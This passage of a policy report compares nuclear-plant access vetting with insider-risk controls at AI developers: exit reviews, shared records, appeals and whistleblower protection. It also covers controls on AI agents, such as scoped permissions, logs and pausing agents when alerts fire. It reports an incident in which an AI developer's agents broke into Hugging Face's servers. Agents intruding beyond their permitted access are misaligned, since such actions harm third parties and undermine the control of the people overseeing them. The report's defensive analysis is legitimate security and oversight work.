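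Only some of the vetting process makes sense for an agent, which has no debts or past employers. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts from four qualities that make a person trustworthy: good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Martin and Mercer think intentions are harder to interpret in AI, but that the other three qualities carry over reasonably well. A developer can test an agent for those three far more thoroughly than it could test a job candidate, by running the agent through thousands of realistic tasks before giving it access. The developer should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or gives the agent new tools, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

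Martin and Mercer warn that users may trust a system too much because it is usually right, and so miss the rare occasion when it does something very damaging.

An employee's authorization should not pass automatically to the employee's agent. The developer should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its current task requires, and those permissions should expire when the task ends. An agent should never have access to anything the employee who started it cannot access, and in most cases it should have access to much less. A researcher admitted to three projects may need help with only one of them, and an agent that could read all three might carry details from one into another. For the same reason, an agent shared by several teams should not store what it learns from one team where another can retrieve it.

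Agents also need lower limits than people on how much they can access. A researcher who can open any document in a project will read a small fraction of them in a week, but an agent could copy them all in minutes. Logs should record both the agent and the person who assigned the task, so an investigator can tell whether the person requested a file or the agent opened it unprompted.

Copying weights should continue to require approval from two people, and an AI agent's approval should not replace either person's. The calculation for 25 employees assumed that one person's dishonesty is independent of another's, but two agents running the same model share its flaws, and whatever misleads one may mislead the other. An agent could still usefully check a request and point out problems.

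When an agent does something that raises doubt, the nuclear practice of suspending access first and investigating afterwards seems right. Pausing an agent is far less disruptive than suspending an employee, and it harms nobody's career. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for training and testing its most capable models with tools. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to on-call staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

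Suspending one agent may not be enough, because every other agent running the same model could have the same fault. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume. The company said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer that relies on one model for most of its work should decide beforehand which tasks people or a different model could take over during a pause.

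## Handling departures, rehiring and shared records

Nuclear plants have considerable experience with turnover because reactors shut down to refuel roughly every two years, when the number of people working at a plant can more than double. About 1,400 temporary workers joined about 1,000 permanent employees when the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State began a 40-day outage in 2021, according to the Associated Press (2021). Arkansas Nuclear One brought in more than 1,200 contract workers to help a staff of just over 1,100, Daily Energy Insider reported. Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania planned to use more than 2,200 extra workers for one outage, many of them from outside the area, according to NS Energy.

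Outages typically last three to four weeks (Mandelli, St. Germain and colleagues, *Optimizing nuclear plant outages*, 2025), and many of the workers then move to another plant. WECTEC Staffing Services, which recruits for outages, asks workers to submit a wish list of plants for the coming season. Plants also struggle to keep their permanent staff. The Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program (2024) attributes this partly to retirements and changes in the workforce, and expects the labor market to worsen over the next decade.

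### Clearing workers who move from plant to plant

A plant can't investigate 1,400 people from scratch for a month's work. The Code of Federal Regulations lets it rely on checks that another plant has already done, as long as the other plant kept them up to the rule's standard. What remains to be done depends on how long the worker has been without access:

| Time without access | Main checks for a worker who left on good terms |
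|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | New consent, updated personal history, identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Work history since access ended, due within five business days after the worker returns |
| More than 365 days but less than three years | Work history since access ended, covering every employer from the past year, and a new psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | The full initial process |

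A worker who has been away for two months can therefore be back inside before the plant has heard from anyone about those months. If an employer is slow to answer and the plant knows of nothing disqualifying from the past five years, the plant has ten business days to finish its check instead of five. Ten business days is half of a four-week outage. The NRC presumably accepts the risk because the worker has already passed a full investigation and was under observation until recently.

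If one plant denies a worker access, none of these shortcuts apply. The worker may still apply elsewhere, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization*, but the next plant will be able to see the denial and must complete the full initial process before letting the worker in.

### The industry's shared database

Plants exchange this information through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). By 2010, all 104 operating US reactors used it to give workers site access faster, according to Areva's *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing* (2010). Areva, a French nuclear company, had been running the database for more than 20 years. Plants that join sign an agreement to follow the access guide published by the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2014). Because they follow a common standard, plants can reasonably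 trust each other's work, and NEI's *EB 16-26a* encourages them to standardize further.

If a plant learns something new and unfavorable about a worker, it must notify the reviewing official the same day at every site where the worker currently has access. The rule also protects workers from some damaging entries. If a plant withdraws access only because its own paperwork is late, it must record the withdrawal for other plants to see but may not describe it as a denial. Once the worker passes the overdue check, the plant must remove anything that links the worker to the withdrawal.

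Nobody's file moves without a signature, but workers have little choice about signing, because refusal is grounds for denial.

Control of the database has caused trouble between companies too. When NextEra Energy, which owns several nuclear plants, left NEI, the trade and lobbying group cut off those plants' access to PADS, a tool for screening workers. NextEra sued and lost because the judge found that the agreement limited participation to NEI's members, according to *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*.

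### Moves between AI rivals

Much of the public evidence on employees moving between AI developers concerns Elon Musk's xAI. Eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time in 2025, according to a ruling quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Time (2026) reported in May that more than 50 employees had gone to competitors since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that all 11 of Musk's co-founders have also left.

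These counts show that a whole group with overlapping knowledge can move to a rival within months. They don't give a retention rate because they come without a headcount, and a company going through a takeover probably loses people unusually fast.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its Grok model and had access to all of the company's technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) gives the company's account of how he left, and Li has denied wrongdoing.

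In July 2025 Li received about $7 million from selling xAI shares, with the last payment arriving on July 25. xAI alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage that same day, after renaming and compressing them, and that he deleted his browser history and system logs. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused him in court of taking its "entire code base". He resigned on July 28 to join OpenAI. On August 1, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company documents.

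A routine review of security logs revealed the copying on August 11, eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. xAI demanded its files back, and says Li changed the password to the main storage account that day. It also says he later admitted the theft in person and in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present, and then claimed to have forgotten the new password.

The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room on August 27, the day before xAI sued him, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a collection of posts by a trade-secret lawyer. On September 2 the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025) that required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from generative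 AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. Li's lawyers objected that some of this could force him to incriminate himself, and the judge let him invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there.

xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of encouraging the theft. The judge dismissed that case in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. Asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she ruled, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. The suit against Li and the FBI's investigation of him were both still open that month, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. The restraining order rested on a preliminary look at the evidence, and no trial has tested xAI's account.

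If that account is right, better vetting would have achieved little. xAI says that it runs background checks on staff who may see its data, and a credit check would have shown recent wealth rather than financial trouble. Monitoring did better. xAI discovered the copying after 17 days, while Google took 19 months in Linwei Ding's case.

The weak point was the exit process. xAI says that it relied on the certificate and let Li leave without investigating further. Google made a similar mistake when it accepted Ding's affidavit that he had deleted its files. A signed statement gives a company grounds to sue, but someone who has stolen files can sign it falsely. xAI already had the logs it needed, and if someone had read them when Li resigned, the company could have confronted him while he was still an employee.

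### What AI developers would gain from sharing records

The main attraction of PADS is speed, which matters much less to AI developers because they hire throughout the year and can give a new researcher ordinary work while the checks continue. If 100 of the illustrative developer's 400 yearly hires for tiers 2 to 4 came from companies in a sharing scheme, and each shared record saved four hours of checking, the developer would save 400 hours a year, about a fifth of one investigator's time. Even that saving would require a common standard for vetting, which developers don't have.

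The stronger argument for sharing is that former employers say little in references, so someone who stole files before leaving one developer could join the next with a clean reference. Under a nuclear-style scheme, xAI would have updated the shared record on August 11, and OpenAI would have seen the entry before Li's first day. OpenAI would have had its own reasons to want this warning, since a company takes on legal risk when it hires someone who has a rival's code on a personal account.

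But on August 11 the entry would have been an accusation by xAI, which was losing staff to OpenAI and would soon sue it. When xAI later asked for six months to look for more evidence against OpenAI, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but a scheme that let any developer block a hire by filing an entry would tempt all of them to use it against people who leave.

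### Blacklisting, collusion and mistakes

A shared record could easily become a blacklist. A former xAI engineer claims that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 also disagree about what happened. In either case, a database might record only that the person broke company policy. An electrician whom the nuclear industry turns away can work at a gas plant, but a blacklisted AI researcher would have few alternatives because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

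Honest mistakes would do similar damage. If five developers the size of the illustrative one each lost 400 people a year from their sensitive tiers, 2,000 people would leave annually. If one in 1,000 of them had taken secrets, there would be two thieves a year. If the developers wrongly blamed one in 200 of the innocent people, they would add about ten false entries a year. If entries were kept for five years, the minimum for denial records at nuclear plants, about 50 innocent people would be in the database at any time. A nuclear-style bar would shut them out of all five companies until one was willing to investigate them again.

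The companies would also have to avoid colluding over hiring. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other technology companies of agreeing not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. A shared record could produce the same result without an agreement. If a developer could see that a rival had looked up one of its researchers, it would know the researcher was interviewing there, and could make a counteroffer or cut the person out of projects.

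Defamation law adds a further risk. California law gives employers some protection when they answer a prospective employer's questions honestly and without malice, but that protection may not cover an unprompted accusation sent to every company in the field. A body that compiled such records for employers might also fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would at least give people a way to dispute their records.

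A much narrower scheme would avoid most of these problems. Each record could contain only:

- confirmation of the person's identity
- the dates and tier of their access
- which checks the developer completed, and when
- any serious security violation that the developer established after the person had a chance to contest it

The shared record would leave out performance, opinions, unproven suspicions and ordinary dismissals. The next developer could ask for the record only after making an offer and getting the candidate's written permission. An independent body would pass it on without telling the former employer who had asked. Any developer that met the vetting standard could join the system, whether or not it belonged to a trade group. An adverse entry should prompt an interview and a fresh investigation, but it should not automatically disqualify the candidate.

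This scheme would not have stopped Li from starting at OpenAI, because xAI could not have established a violation in eight days. A developer in that position would still have to go to court or write to the new employer directly. The narrow scheme gives up some security, but until developers share a standard that someone independent enforces, accepting that loss seems better than letting rivals suspend one another's hires.

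They could start without a database. A developer could give each departing employee a digitally signed statement with the same contents, and the employee would decide who saw it. There would be no central store for a foreign intelligence service to steal. People with something to hide would withhold the statement, but a new employer could ask why.

### What an exit process can do

A developer should begin the exit process when someone gives notice, not on the last day. For anyone in tiers 2 to 4, it should do the following that day:

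- **Cut access.** Remove access to weights and sensitive projects, and leave only what the person needs to hand over work.
- **Stop indirect access.** Cancel access keys, change shared passwords, and shut down AI agents running under the person's identity. Ding returned to Google on a guest badge after the company had suspended his network access, so the building's front desk needs to know too.
- **Collect equipment.** Take back laptops and drives, and preserve a copy of their contents before anyone reuses them.
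- **Review transfers.** Look for unusual copying, uploads and deleted logs, going back at least 90 days for tier 2 and a year for tiers 3 and 4.

The review matters mainly because a thief can copy files before resigning, as Li allegedly did three days beforehand. At three hours each, reviewing 400 departures would take 1,200 hours a year. Investigators' time is better spent on these reviews than on most alerts, because the reviewer knows whom to examine and the person is still there to answer questions.

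If a developer cuts access on the day of notice and employees see colleagues escorted out of the building, they will keep their own plans to leave secret until the last moment, and managers will lose the chance to reduce access gradually. The developer should apply the same steps to everyone, explain them when people join, and keep paying departing employees through the notice period.

Personal devices are harder to deal with. xAI's contract required departing staff to give it access to their personal systems when it reasonably asked, but the company says Li left out several accounts. A developer can't search a former employee's home computer without permission or a court order, and it may not know that an account exists. Blocking uploads to personal storage is more reliable than searching for the files afterward.

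### What leaves with the person

No exit process can remove what a researcher remembers. In many states an employer could ask for a non-compete agreement, which bars someone from joining a rival for a period after leaving. California voids nearly all of these agreements for employees, wherever they signed them. The SL5 Task Force's draft would have custodians of weights accept restrictions that apply after they leave. In California, those restrictions could protect particular secrets but generally could not stop someone from joining a competitor.

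California also rejects the theory of inevitable disclosure, which some other states accept. The theory lets an employer argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that they are bound to use the old employer's secrets. Beck Reed Riden explains that a California court refused to adopt it in 2002 because it would in effect create a non-compete agreement. The order against Li was different because it depended on files he had allegedly taken, and the ban on AI work was to end once xAI confirmed that the files were gone. That condition still let a competitor decide when he could work in AI again.

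Suing afterwards is a poor substitute, because it is hard to prove that a rival used a secret. In a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a judge inferred copying partly because an employee's new company had shown advanced abilities only ten weeks after the employee left the old one. AI models improve so often that a sudden advance is much weaker evidence of copying, and the evidence of how the rival made it is inside the rival's systems.

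What a departing researcher knows becomes less valuable as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a researcher who spent eight months away from the field would return with methods that needed about twice as much computing power as the latest ones. A developer could therefore offer its most knowledgeable people several months' paid leave before they start elsewhere. In California they could probably refuse and start at a rival immediately, so the offer would have to be generous, and a rival could outbid it.

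Under the intervals in the nuclear rules, a researcher who returns to a developer after 14 months at a startup would need a work history check and a new psychological assessment. The developer should pay more attention to where she has been than to how long she was away. It should ask who funded the startup, whether she still owns shares in it, and whether she has any of its files. Even if she was away for only a few weeks, her manager should build a new access list from the work she is about to do instead of restoring her old permissions.

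## Appeals, dissent and researchers' resistance to vetting

Most people who fail a screening test will be innocent. Some could prove it if they saw the evidence, and others may suspect that they were really rejected for criticizing the company. Nuclear law lets workers contest access decisions and forbids plant operators from punishing anyone for raising a safety concern.

### Contesting a decision at a nuclear plant

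Applicants for nuclear access must give informed consent and can correct their files. If an applicant withdraws consent partway through, the plant finishes the checks already under way but can't start new ones, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

If a plant denies someone access or ends it for cause, that person can learn the grounds and ask for an impartial internal review. They can also make a written request for all the information about the decision, which the plant must provide promptly. The plant may redact private details, including the names of sources.

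Suppose a former employer tells a nuclear plant that a welder was fired for stealing tools, having confused her with a colleague. If the plant told her only that she was untrustworthy, she would not know what to dispute. Once she reads the allegation, she can send the plant her own termination letter, even if she never learns who made the mistake.

These rights have gaps. The reviewer works for the company that made the decision, and a temporary withdrawal during an investigation doesn't trigger a review. The welder has no access during the review, and the regulation sets no deadline for finishing it. Most outages last only a few weeks, so she could lose the job even if she wins her appeal.

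Some unionized workers have taken their cases to outside arbitrators. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled, in a dispute between the plant owner Exelon and an electrical workers' union, that NRC regulations permitted this. The NRC's staff disagreed and recommended a new rule, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016). The staff later changed its mind, and in August 2019 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the rulemaking. Morgan Lewis' *NRC ends rulemaking on third party reviews of access authorization* (2019) warned that the law remained ambiguous and that a plant could face enforcement after restoring someone's access.

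The NRC uses a more independent process for its own security clearances. Under the regulation as published by FindLaw, a three-person panel reviews the record, and two members must come from outside the security field. NRC employees can't sit on a panel that judges another NRC employee. AI developers would do better to copy this panel than the internal review at nuclear plants, because few AI researchers have a union that can take their case to an arbitrator.

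### Protecting workers who raise safety concerns

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* (10 CFR 50.7, 2011) bars nuclear plants and their contractors from punishing employees who report possible safety violations to the NRC or to their own employer. It also protects employees who testify before Congress or refuse to do something illegal after pointing out the problem. The ban covers dismissal and any other action that affects pay or working conditions, so a plant could not lawfully withdraw an employee's access as punishment for any of these acts.

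An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to rehire the person and pay lost wages and damages. The NRC can separately fine the company or suspend its license. Companies may not use a contract or settlement to discourage employees from talking to the NRC.

Raising a concern doesn't make someone immune from discipline. If an engineer reports a faulty valve and then lends his badge to a stranger, the plant can still remove his access. Cases are harder when the company has both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory motive. Under the federal statute behind the rule, an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

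Since 1996 the NRC has also expected plants to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment," in which people feel free to raise concerns. It issued that policy the year the Millstone plant in Connecticut became a national scandal. George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, had found in 1992 that the plant was moving one reactor's fuel to the storage pool sooner after shutdown than its license allowed. He pressed his managers for about two years before going to the NRC, and Time magazine put him on its cover in March 1996.

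An NRC review group concluded that for years Millstone had not tolerated dissent. In October 1996 the agency ordered the company to hire an independent outside team to oversee how it treated employees' concerns. The company could not restart its reactors until it satisfied the NRC, and the reactor Galatis had complained about never restarted.

Millstone is mixed evidence for the nuclear system. Retaliation had been banned for more than a decade but still happened, and NRC staff had known about the fuel practice before Galatis complained. But once the NRC acted, it could keep the reactors shut until the company changed. A researcher at an AI developer has no regulator with that power to turn to.

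### The scientists who sued NASA

Researchers may also object to vetting itself. The best-known legal challenge came from staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates robotic spacecraft. NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs the staff, so they had never needed the background checks that NASA gave its own civil servants.

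That changed after President George W. Bush ordered a common identification standard for federal facilities in 2004. In 2007 NASA told JPL's staff that anyone who hadn't completed a standard background check by October would lose access to the laboratory and could lose their job. Twenty-eight scientists, engineers and other employees sued that August. One was the lead troubleshooter for the $568 million Kepler space telescope, and another had designed trajectories for the Apollo Moon landings. The government did not classify any of their jobs as sensitive.

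They objected to a question about treatment or counseling for recent illegal drug use. They also objected to a form that the government would send to their references, former landlords and others, asking for any adverse information about matters such as their finances, mental stability and "general behavior or conduct". They feared how NASA would use the answers, because a chart on the laboratory's internal website listed sexual conduct among the factors that might make someone unsuitable.

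An appeals court sided with the employees on the two sets of questions, but in January 2011 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 against them in *NASA v. Nelson*, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the government has more freedom when it manages its own workforce than when it regulates the public. It had to show only that its questions were reasonable, not that they were necessary. The Court found the drug treatment question reasonable partly because it could identify people who were dealing with their problem, and the open-ended form reasonable because private employers ask references similar questions. The employees' status as contractors made no difference, since they did the same kind of work as civil servants.

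The Court also relied on the Privacy Act, which limits how the government may share the information it collects. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects a right to keep personal information private, and found that these checks would not violate it. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have ruled that no such right exists. The Court did not rule on the suitability chart. The appeals court had found the challenge to the chart premature, and the government said that NASA would not use it.

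Later events made the employees' worries look more reasonable, because legal limits on what an agency may disclose don't prevent theft. In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted NASA laptop that held personal information about thousands of employees and contractors. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people.

The federal constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so *NASA v. Nelson* neither permits nor prohibits vetting by AI developers. The case matters more if the government does the vetting, because it suggests that courts would accept fairly broad questions. California's supreme court ruled in 1994 that the state constitution protects privacy against private organizations too, though courts weigh that right against the employer's reasons for asking.

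JPL's experience also suggests that the hardest people to vet may be those who already work for the developer. Applicants can look elsewhere if they dislike the questions, but some of JPL's staff had spent decades there before NASA told them to prove they were trustworthy. A developer introducing access authorization could begin with the few people who can move model weights and explain each question to them. If anyone refuses vetting, the developer could offer them a job that doesn't need access.

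### What suspicion did to scientists

Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories resisted polygraph tests that the Department of Energy introduced after the government began investigating Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts, but in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologized to him for how the government had held him in jail. Scientists argued at public hearings that the polygraph lacked scientific support and would drive away talented people. In a 2003 review, the National Research Council largely agreed with them about the science.

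Morale at Los Alamos was already poor by then. In 2000 two computer drives holding nuclear weapons information went missing from a vault there and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. Former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton, who investigated for the energy secretary, found that the Lee case, the missing drives and a wildfire had together devastated morale and productivity. Some employees had taken out second mortgages to pay for lawyers.

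The staff who first found the drives missing waited about three weeks before telling the department. The wildfire had closed the laboratory for part of that time, but people who expect to be interrogated also have a reason to keep searching without reporting the loss. Developers should worry most about this kind of delay, because behavioral observation depends on staff reporting problems early.

The department eventually scaled back its polygraph screening. In 2003 it proposed cutting the number of people subject to mandatory screening from about 20,000 to about 4,500, and in 2006 it replaced blanket screening with tests for specific causes and some random ones. It is unclear how many scientists left because of the polygraph, since most of the evidence is anecdotal.

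Researchers collected better evidence after the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Xie, Lin and colleagues then surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023):

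- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 61% felt pressure to leave the United States.
- 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.
- 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the percentages could be lower among all such scientists. Departures are stronger evidence than survey answers. A Stanford summary of this research reported that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the country rose by 75% after the initiative began, though the pandemic, visa rules and better jobs in China probably also contributed.

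*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger comparison, between American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties, the scientists with collaborators in China fell behind the other group, mostly in citations and less in the number of papers. Both groups lived through the pandemic, so it can't easily explain the whole difference.

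These investigations were criminal or threatened people's funding, so they were more frightening than a company's background check would be. Still, a relatively small number of prosecutions affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Because so many AI researchers were born or educated abroad, a developer that handled one case badly could lose enough talent to do itself more harm than the insider would have done. Clear rules and a fair appeals process therefore help protect the developer's security.

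### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the fall of 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

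OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called them a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company does not fire people for raising concerns.

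The researchers give a different account. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

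Wang says that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the executive had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, they write, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

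The three also write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Balesni had been talking to people at other companies about keeping AI models easy to monitor. By their account, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They had heard rumors about a leaked memo to the board, but nobody at OpenAI had asked them about it.

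Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and METR declined to comment. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and a company may have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public. But OpenAI could have given each person a written explanation in private, and if Korbak's account is accurate, it did not.

The nuclear process would have required more from the company, at least if it had treated this as a decision about access. The company would have had to explain its grounds, release its evidence on request and let someone uninvolved in the decision review it. Korbak could have produced his instructions for working with METR, and Wang could have produced her requests to the IT department. A monthly review of who could read the executive's email might also have removed Wang's access before she opened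 anything.

The process would not have guaranteed their jobs. An AI developer in California can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. A company could therefore hear an appeal over access fairly and still fire the person, unless it had promised not to.

### How access decisions could silence critics

A manager who wanted to punish a critic could usually find a real security violation to report, because minor ones are common. Suppose that three in ten people with sensitive access commit one in a typical year. Among 100 people who had criticized the company's safety practices, about 30 would have committed a violation. The manager could report those 30 and ignore violations by everyone else. Each case would look sound by itself, and only a comparison with how the company treated other employees would show that the reporting was selective.

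Safety researchers are especially exposed to suspicion because their jobs involve what security teams watch for. They study dangerous AI abilities, talk to outside experts, and ask about projects that aren't theirs. Monitoring employees' messages would increase this risk.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his 2024 dismissal from OpenAI includes this kind of overlap between security and opinion. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he received an official warning for sharing his security memo with the board. Before firing him, the company allegedly questioned him at length about his views on safety and whether his team was loyal to the company. OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak. Investigators could legitimately ask who received a document, but his opinions would prove little about whether he had sent it.

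Even a fair company would have trouble showing that it hadn't retaliated. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI fired another safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who want a federal whistleblower law, argue that almost nobody can prove that such a firing was retaliation. Colleagues who can't tell whether it was may decide to stay quiet.

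### What California's SB 53 protects

California has the main American law written for this situation. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers. It is narrower than the nuclear rule in most respects:

| | Nuclear plants | AI developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of plants and their contractors | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
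| What they can report | Possible violations of nuclear law or NRC requirements | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law |
| Whom they can tell | The NRC, their employer, Congress and others in official proceedings | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
| What they can win | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | A court order, attorney's fees, and remedies under other laws |

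A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve particular kinds of harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A researcher who saw their company exaggerate a model's test results might not know whether this met the standard.

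Many people who notice a danger also fall outside the definition of a covered employee. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

SB 53 gives the employees it does cover some strong protections. It divides the burden of proof as the nuclear statute does, so an employee need only show that a report contributed to the punishment. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees.

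Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, but no one sees a report that accuses them. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general will publish anonymized figures on the reports received. The attorney general has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

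The three OpenAI researchers would have a good argument that they were covered employees under SB 53. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so it would probably not protect Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account is true. It would protect a qualifying warning to his own manager. The law also doesn't specify whether revoking an employee's access counts as retaliation if they keep their job and salary. Courts may well decide that it does, but an employee would have to sue to get a ruling.

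### Safeguards a developer could adopt

A developer can give its staff stronger protection than the law requires. For example, appeals could go to a panel of three people: a security specialist, a senior researcher from another part of the company, and someone from outside it. None should report to the appellant's managers or have taken part in the first decision. If the illustrative developer with 4,000 employees heard 20 appeals a year, and each panel member spent 15 hours on each appeal, the panel would need 900 hours in total, about half of one person's working year.

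The appellant should stay away from sensitive material during the appeal, as at a nuclear plant, but keep their salary and get a decision within ten business days. The same deadline should apply to temporary suspensions, which nuclear workers can't appeal. If the appellant has reported a safety concern in the past year, the panel should review the case automatically and ask how the company treated other people who broke the same rule.

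The developer should also give all staff a written list of the reasons someone can lose access. JPL's suitability chart frightened people partly because they didn't know whether NASA would use it. The criteria should describe conduct, such as copying restricted files or hiding a paid outside job. They should exclude opinions about safety, signatures on petitions and lawful reports to the authorities. The developer should never revoke access because it no longer trusts someone without citing the facts that led to the doubt. For people who can move model weights, those facts can justify suspension before anyone has proved them.

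This approach makes it slightly harder to remove a real spy, who could file a safety complaint to avoid removal. The added risk is small if the developer can suspend access first and hear the appeal afterward. An unproven suspicion would still be hard to resolve when revealing the evidence would expose a source. In that case, the panel could see all the evidence and give the person a summary detailed enough to answer.

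Developers need separate rules for working with outside evaluators, agreed on before an investigation begins. The developer could name the employees who may speak to each organization, list the kinds of information they may share, and provide a secure channel that keeps a record. Nobody should need permission to contact a regulator. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. The first time an employee misreads such a rule in good faith, the developer should respond with a correction.

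Finally, the developer should publish how many people it denied access, how many lost it, how many appealed and how many won. It should also tell the panel how many of those who lost access had previously raised safety concerns. Suppose 100 of the illustrative developer's 2,000 people with sensitive access had raised concerns, and 20 people lost access in a year. If the decisions had nothing to do with those concerns, about one of the 20 would be someone who had raised them. Four or more would turn up by chance less than 2% of the time.

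A result like that would justify an investigation, but it would not prove retaliation. People who raise safety concerns may also share more information with outsiders and so break more rules. A single act of retaliation would not show up in the figures. The numbers are small enough that colleagues might guess who was involved, so the developer may need to publish combined totals for two or three years.

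## Who grants access, who audits, and who pays

Figures on denials and appeals are useful only if someone outside the security team can check them. At a nuclear plant, the law divides that work among the company that runs the plant, its auditors and the NRC, and the company pays for nearly all of it.

### Who answers for a nuclear access decision

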